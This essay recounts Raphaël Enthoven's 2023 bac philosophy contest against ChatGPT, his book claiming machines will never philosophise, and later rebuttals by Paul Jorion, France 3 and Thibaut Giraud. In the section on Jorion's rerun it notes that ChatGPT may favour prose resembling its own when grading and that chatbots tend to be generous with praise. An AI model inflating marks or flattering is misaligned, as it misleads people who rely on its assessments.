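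## The exam against ChatGPT and the book on artificial intelligence

In 2013 Enthoven had already written about a talking machine, the GPS, whose voice isn't really speaking to the driver. He came to artificial intelligence in 2023, when Armand Derhy, the director of a business school, the Paris School of Technology & Business, suggested that he compete against ChatGPT on that year's bac philosophy question. Enthoven accepted at once. The American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next.

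*Épreuve du bac de philo* (Pessis, 2023) announced the contest in Le Figaro eight days beforehand and described Derhy's aim as playful rather than scientific. Derhy's school, which had recently opened in Paris, teaches computing and management. He wanted to start a discussion about whether the technology was dangerous and how students, teachers and managers should adapt to it. A match with a celebrity was a sensible way to do that, but a weak basis for a theory of what machines can think.

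### The contest of 14 June 2023

Under the rules Pessis described, Enthoven and ChatGPT would start at 2 pm on the day of the bac and answer a question that pupils had faced that morning. They would have one hour instead of the usual four. Someone else would copy out both texts and give them to two markers. One was the novelist Éliette Abécassis, who had taught philosophy at the university of Caen as a young agrégée. The other was Lev Fraenckel, whom Pessis introduced as a teacher at the university of Strasbourg with a programme on YouTube and TikTok.

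Two teachers reputed to be AI experts took turns preparing ChatGPT for the exam, giving it information about the final-year syllabus and guesses about likely questions. They also set it up to produce a plan as soon as it received the question.

The question, *Le bonheur est-il affaire de raison ?* ("Is happiness a matter of reason?"), was the first on the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale's paper. A candidate can easily answer it badly by filling a page with Epicurus, who recommended working out which pleasures are worth having, and another with people who are happy by luck or temperament. The difficulty is in the words "a matter of", because reason may help people get what they want without helping them work out what would make them happy. Kant thought it couldn't do the second, and called happiness an ideal of the imagination. A candidate who notices this difficulty can work on a problem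 instead of listing philosophers for and against.

Enthoven got 20/20 and ChatGPT 11/20, according to *Intelligence artificielle* (2024), an article in the Belgian business daily L'Écho. The article doesn't give the markers' reasons, and neither it nor Pessis names the version of ChatGPT used. In June 2023 free users had GPT-3.5, while subscribers could use GPT-4, a much stronger model that OpenAI had released in March. The 11 may therefore not reflect what the best chatbot of the time could do.

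### How much the marks prove

Copying out the texts hid the handwriting and layout but not the style. Before the contest, Abécassis told Pessis that a few sentences, or perhaps a paragraph or two, would be enough to tell the scripts apart. She expected Enthoven's to contain a human analysis, a form of morality and *un supplément d'âme*, an "extra portion of soul", which she believed no machine could ever have. The phrase comes from Bergson, who thought humanity needed more soul to match the power its machines had given it.

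If Abécassis was right that she would recognise Enthoven's text, the marking was not really anonymous, because there were only two scripts and identifying one identified the other. A marker who believes that only humans can supply the best part of an essay may well reward a text for being human. The organisers could easily have reduced this problem by mixing the two scripts with twenty from pupils and asking more teachers to mark them all.

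The nine-point gap between 11 and 20 would still be unusually large for a disagreement between markers. When philosophy and literature teachers in a workshop at the Académie de Besançon (2023) re-marked a real script from another bac paper, they gave it 14, while the original examiners had given it 12. That is only one script, and other pairs of markers surely disagree by more than two points.

The workshop also suggests one explanation for the 20. The philosophy teachers there agreed that they could not expect as much from a two-hour essay as from a four-hour dissertation, and after discussion they raised one mark for that reason. Abécassis and Fraenckel may have made a similar allowance for Enthoven's text, which he wrote in one hour. Perfect marks are otherwise hard to explain, because French philosophy examiners tend to mark low. They gave even the successful candidates in the 2025 agrégation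 an average below 12.

Some of the conditions favoured ChatGPT. The short time limit handicapped Enthoven but not a program that writes a page in seconds, and he had no coaches. But ChatGPT was up against an agrégé with two decades of practice at explaining philosophy in public, a far harder rival than an average pupil. Its mark of 11 was also above 10, the average a candidate needs to pass the bac. The contest is therefore decent evidence that a very good philosophy teacher could outwrite ChatGPT in mid-2023. It also suggests that ChatGPT could already produce acceptable school philosophy, which was the more surprising result for anyone who remembered the chatbots of 2021.

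### *L'Esprit artificiel*

Enthoven's victory over ChatGPT is central to the argument of *L'Esprit artificiel* ("The Artificial Mind"), a short essay he published in 2024 that runs to 168 pages in paperback. According to L'Écho, he maintains in it that a machine will never be a philosopher. The publisher quotes Nathan Devers, who praised Enthoven in the magazine Transfuge for demystifying AI with the help of texts older than the technology. This is Enthoven's usual method, which he also used to connect a hand dryer to the *Odyssey*.

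In its description of the paperback edition of Enthoven (2025), *L'Esprit artificiel*, the publisher grants that AI is transforming science, law, medicine and military affairs. It then asks whether this is true of "all" fields of competence and answers "No!", echoing the opening of every Asterix album, in which one Gaulish village still holds out against the Romans. Here the holdout is philosophy, where the publisher says AI *ne sert à rien* (is useless). In the publisher's account, ChatGPT can find a recipe for whatever is in the fridge, write a poem to order and summarise the available knowledge in seconds, but it fails when asked to reflect. It lacks a *je-ne-sais-quoi* ("I don't know what"), and the publisher adds that asking why thought is beyond the machine amounts to asking why humanity still puzzles it.

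This conflates two claims that need different evidence. The first is that machines write poor philosophy. An exam is a reasonable way to test this claim, which is about texts and can be true of one model and false of the next. The second is that nothing a machine writes could ever be philosophy, however good it looks. No mark can test this claim, because if it is true, a machine that earned 20/20 would still not have philosophised, and one that earned 11/20 failed for reasons unrelated to its mark.

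The best argument for the second claim depends on what an author does, regardless of what the text contains. A recording of the words "I promise" creates no obligation, because nobody has promised anything. Someone could similarly argue that writing a philosophical essay means committing to a position, which a language model does not do. The ministry suggests something similar in its guidance on the dissertation, where it asks pupils to take "full responsibility" for their argument. This view is serious, but it makes the contest irrelevant, because examiners mark scripts without checking whether their authors are committed to what they wrote.

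Enthoven could reply that ChatGPT got only 11 because the absence of thought shows on the page. That plausibly explains a mediocre essay, but it turns the second claim back into the first. Anyone who relies on it has to accept that a better essay from a later model would count against Enthoven, so a mark from June 2023 can't justify the word "never" in his thesis.

A dossier for teachers from Projet EEE (2023) contains a more durable defence of philosophy against the chatbot. It compares thinking to gymnastics, in which athletes have to train their own bodies and no robot can build muscle for them. The argument holds however well the machine writes, and it applies equally to a pupil who pays a person to write the essay. Ariane Nicolas of *Philosophie Magazine*, whom the publisher also quotes, called Enthoven's book a plea against ChatGPT "and for the teaching of philosophy". His case for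 teaching philosophy is stronger than his case against ChatGPT, because the value of an exercise to the person doing it doesn't depend on the limits of machines.

### Paul Jorion's rerun

The first reply came within weeks from Paul Jorion, a Belgian anthropologist who has also worked as an AI researcher and co-founded an AI start-up. He had just published his own book on AI, and he disagreed with Enthoven about almost everything. That spring, the Blog de Paul Jorion ran a post titled "AI: philosophy is a body of knowledge like any other", which almost directly contradicts what Enthoven believes about philosophy.

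Jorion replayed the match with GPT-4 and asked chatbots to mark the results. L'Écho published the marks on 6 April 2024:

| Marker | Enthoven | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Abécassis and Fraenckel, June 2023 | 20 | 11 |
| Claude 3, a model from the company Anthropic, 2024 | 19 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, 2024 | 13.6 | 17.6 |

The bottom row deserves the least trust because ChatGPT was marking its own text, and a model may well give higher marks to prose that resembles its own. Claude's draw is better evidence, since Claude comes from a different company. But Claude gave both scripts 19, which doesn't distinguish between them, and chatbots tend to be generous with praise. The two AI markers' marks for Enthoven also differed by 5.4 points, more than the four-point lead ChatGPT gave the machine.

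Another difficulty is that Jorion changed the machine's text and the markers at the same time. If GPT-4 did better than its predecessor in the first match, it may have written a better essay, or the software may have marked more generously than Abécassis. Claude gave Enthoven 19, close to the 20 he received from humans, which is mild evidence that its scale is comparable to theirs. To settle the matter, Jorion would have needed human markers who didn't know that any of the scripts came from a machine.

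His experiment nevertheless weakened Enthoven's case. Enthoven had drawn a permanent conclusion from one contest, and a simple repetition less than a year later gave a different result. L'Écho sensibly remarked that the new marks did not settle the debate. But they did show how much the original result might depend on the marker and the model used.

The paperback of *L'Esprit artificiel* came out on 5 February 2025, ten months after Jorion's marks, and its description still calls AI useless in philosophy.

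### A worse mark, and a book

A later test had the opposite result. France 3 Hauts-de-France, a regional channel of French public television, had ChatGPT write on the question "Is the truth always convincing?" and gave the text to a philosophy teacher in Amiens. Pupils had faced that question on 16 June 2025, as Delastre (2025) reported in *Lillebonne. Baccalauréat : la philo est-elle toujours l'épreuve tant redoutée ?* The teacher gave the text 8/20, according to *A teacher corrects a thesis paper from ChatGPT*, an article on the German gaming site Mein-MMO.

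Unlike the 2023 marks, this one came with reasons. The teacher found the essay clear, well organised and free of language errors, but too academic. It displayed its outline instead of working it into the argument, so it read as a series of points. The analysis lacked depth and offered no original view of the question. The essay also changed the question from whether the truth is *always* convincing to whether it is *enough* to convince.

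The last complaint concerns two questions that are nearly the same in strict logic, since if truth is enough to convince, it convinces every time. But in a dissertation, a writer asked whether truth "always" convinces looks for the people and circumstances that resist it, while one asked whether truth is "enough" considers what else is needed, such as proof or a trustworthy speaker. French examiners expect candidates to build the problem from the wording of the question, so the teacher was right to take marks off.

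Part of the other criticism should go to the people who wrote the prompt. They had asked ChatGPT to write as a pupil would while aiming for the best possible mark, and to propose an introduction, a development and a conclusion, which is roughly a request for a visible outline. The teacher also knew that a machine had written the essay. The channel acknowledged that this had probably affected the mark and that another prompt or another AI might have done better or worse. The fall from 11 in 2023 to 8 in 2025 is not evidence that ChatGPT had declined, because the question and the marker were different and nobody had spent days coaching it this time.

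All these marks are now out of date. As of December 2026, the companies have replaced every model in these tests with far more capable ones. A fair assessment of how well AI can answer a bac question would require new answers, marked blind.

People were already using AI for philosophy outside the exam hall. In May 2025 *Philosophie Magazine*, which Enthoven had helped to launch, devoted an article to *Hypnocratie*, an essay written with AI and credited to Jianwei Xun. Lacroix (2025), in *L'IA est un outil d'une puissance extraordinaire pour construire des concepts*, explained that the magazine bought the French rights because it was so astonished by the book's origin and reception. The title, a quotation, translates as "AI is an extraordinarily powerful tool for constructing concepts".

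*Hypnocratie* counts heavily against the slogan that AI is useless in philosophy. It doesn't refute the thesis that a machine will never be a philosopher, because a tool, such as a library, can be useful to philosophers without being one. Its makers wrote it *with* AI, so a defender of Enthoven can credit the philosophy to the people involved.

### Thibaut Giraud and the lost monopoly

Thibaut Giraud, who makes popular philosophy videos under the name Monsieur Phi, later attacked the idea behind the match, whereas Jorion had mostly attacked its result. Around the end of May 2024, Giraud released a video titled "Enthoven vs. ChatGPT: Who Is the Impostor?" The following year he published *La Parole aux machines* ("Over to the Machines"), a 480-page introduction to the philosophy of large language models. It opens with the thesis that "we have lost the monopoly on language".

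In *Robots parleurs*, a May 2026 review for the online journal La Vie des idées, Anselin names Enthoven as one of the two main targets of Giraud's criticism of hasty talk about AI in the media. The other is the engineer Luc Julia, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence Does Not Exist*.

Much of Giraud's case is about the "stochastic parrot", a nickname critics gave language models because, in their view, they repeat scraps of text according to probabilities. Giraud accepts that a model calculates the probability of the next word at each step, but he denies that this fully explains what the model does. One of his examples is a model that researchers trained only on written records of chess moves. The researchers found artificial neurons, the small calculating units that make up the model, whose activity varied with whether a piece stood on a particular square. When they changed the values of those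 neurons as if the piece had been removed, the model's next moves changed to fit a board without it.

If the model had only been repeating familiar sequences, this intervention should have produced nonsense. The coherent change suggests that it had built an internal picture of the board, though an imperfect one, since it still made mistakes. This weakens any argument that a model can't be thinking about anything because it predicts words. But the result doesn't show that a model can do philosophy, since tracking a bishop is very different from noticing that a question about happiness is badly put.

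Giraud's point about prompts applies more directly to the contest. Engineers don't program a language model's abilities one by one but discover them, often by finding the right prompt. Since the number of possible prompts is practically infinite, it is very hard to show that a model can't do a task. A disappointing essay shows only how this model performed with these instructions. Enthoven can fairly answer that two teachers had done their best with ChatGPT in 2023, but the failure of two people over a few days is weak evidence that a language model can't write a good essay.

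Giraud also answers the claim that no machine could think even in principle. As a functionalist, he defines a belief or a desire by its causes and its effects on behaviour and other mental states. On this view the material is unimportant, and a computer with the right organisation could have a mind. The classic objection is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a book of instructions for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. People outside the room think that someone inside understands Chinese, but the man doesn't. Giraud replies that the man is only one part of the system, and that the question is whether the man and his book together understand Chinese.

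That reply blocks Searle's argument but gives no independent reason to believe that the room understands Chinese. Someone who rejects functionalism will find little here to change their mind. Anselin regrets that Giraud doesn't examine more radical rivals, such as Michel Bitbol's view that thought depends on a living body.

Giraud accuses some defenders of human uniqueness of a motte-and-bailey fallacy. They announce that a machine will never do some specific task, and when a machine does it, they retreat to a vague difference between humans and machines. Anselin doesn't attach this charge to Enthoven by name, and it fits him imperfectly, since his publisher's pitch included the *je-ne-sais-quoi* alongside the bold claim, so it isn't a later retreat. But because Enthoven holds both positions, he can always fall back on one when a reader objects to the other.

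Anselin recommends Giraud's book for its clarity but has doubts about its thesis. He notes that Giraud describes language models as simulators without intentions of their own, yet also grants them some autonomy over their values, which sounds too human. He argues that whether people have lost their monopoly on language depends on what speaking is. Machines now compete with people if speaking means producing coherent text in a conversation that could pass for one with a human, but the answer is less clear if it requires an intention, lived experience and a place in social practices. He cites the philosopher Éloïse Boisseau's warning against a "metonymic trap", in which readers credit a machine with intelligence that comes from what they themselves do with its output.

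Enthoven could use this warning, since it offers a reason why an essay, even a good one, might impress a marker without anyone having thought it. But Anselin also suggests that those who believe in a difference between humans and machines should give up "the temptation of the ineffable" and examine carefully how human speech differs from machine text. A *je-ne-sais-quoi* is something ineffable, so Enthoven would have to say what it is to follow this advice.
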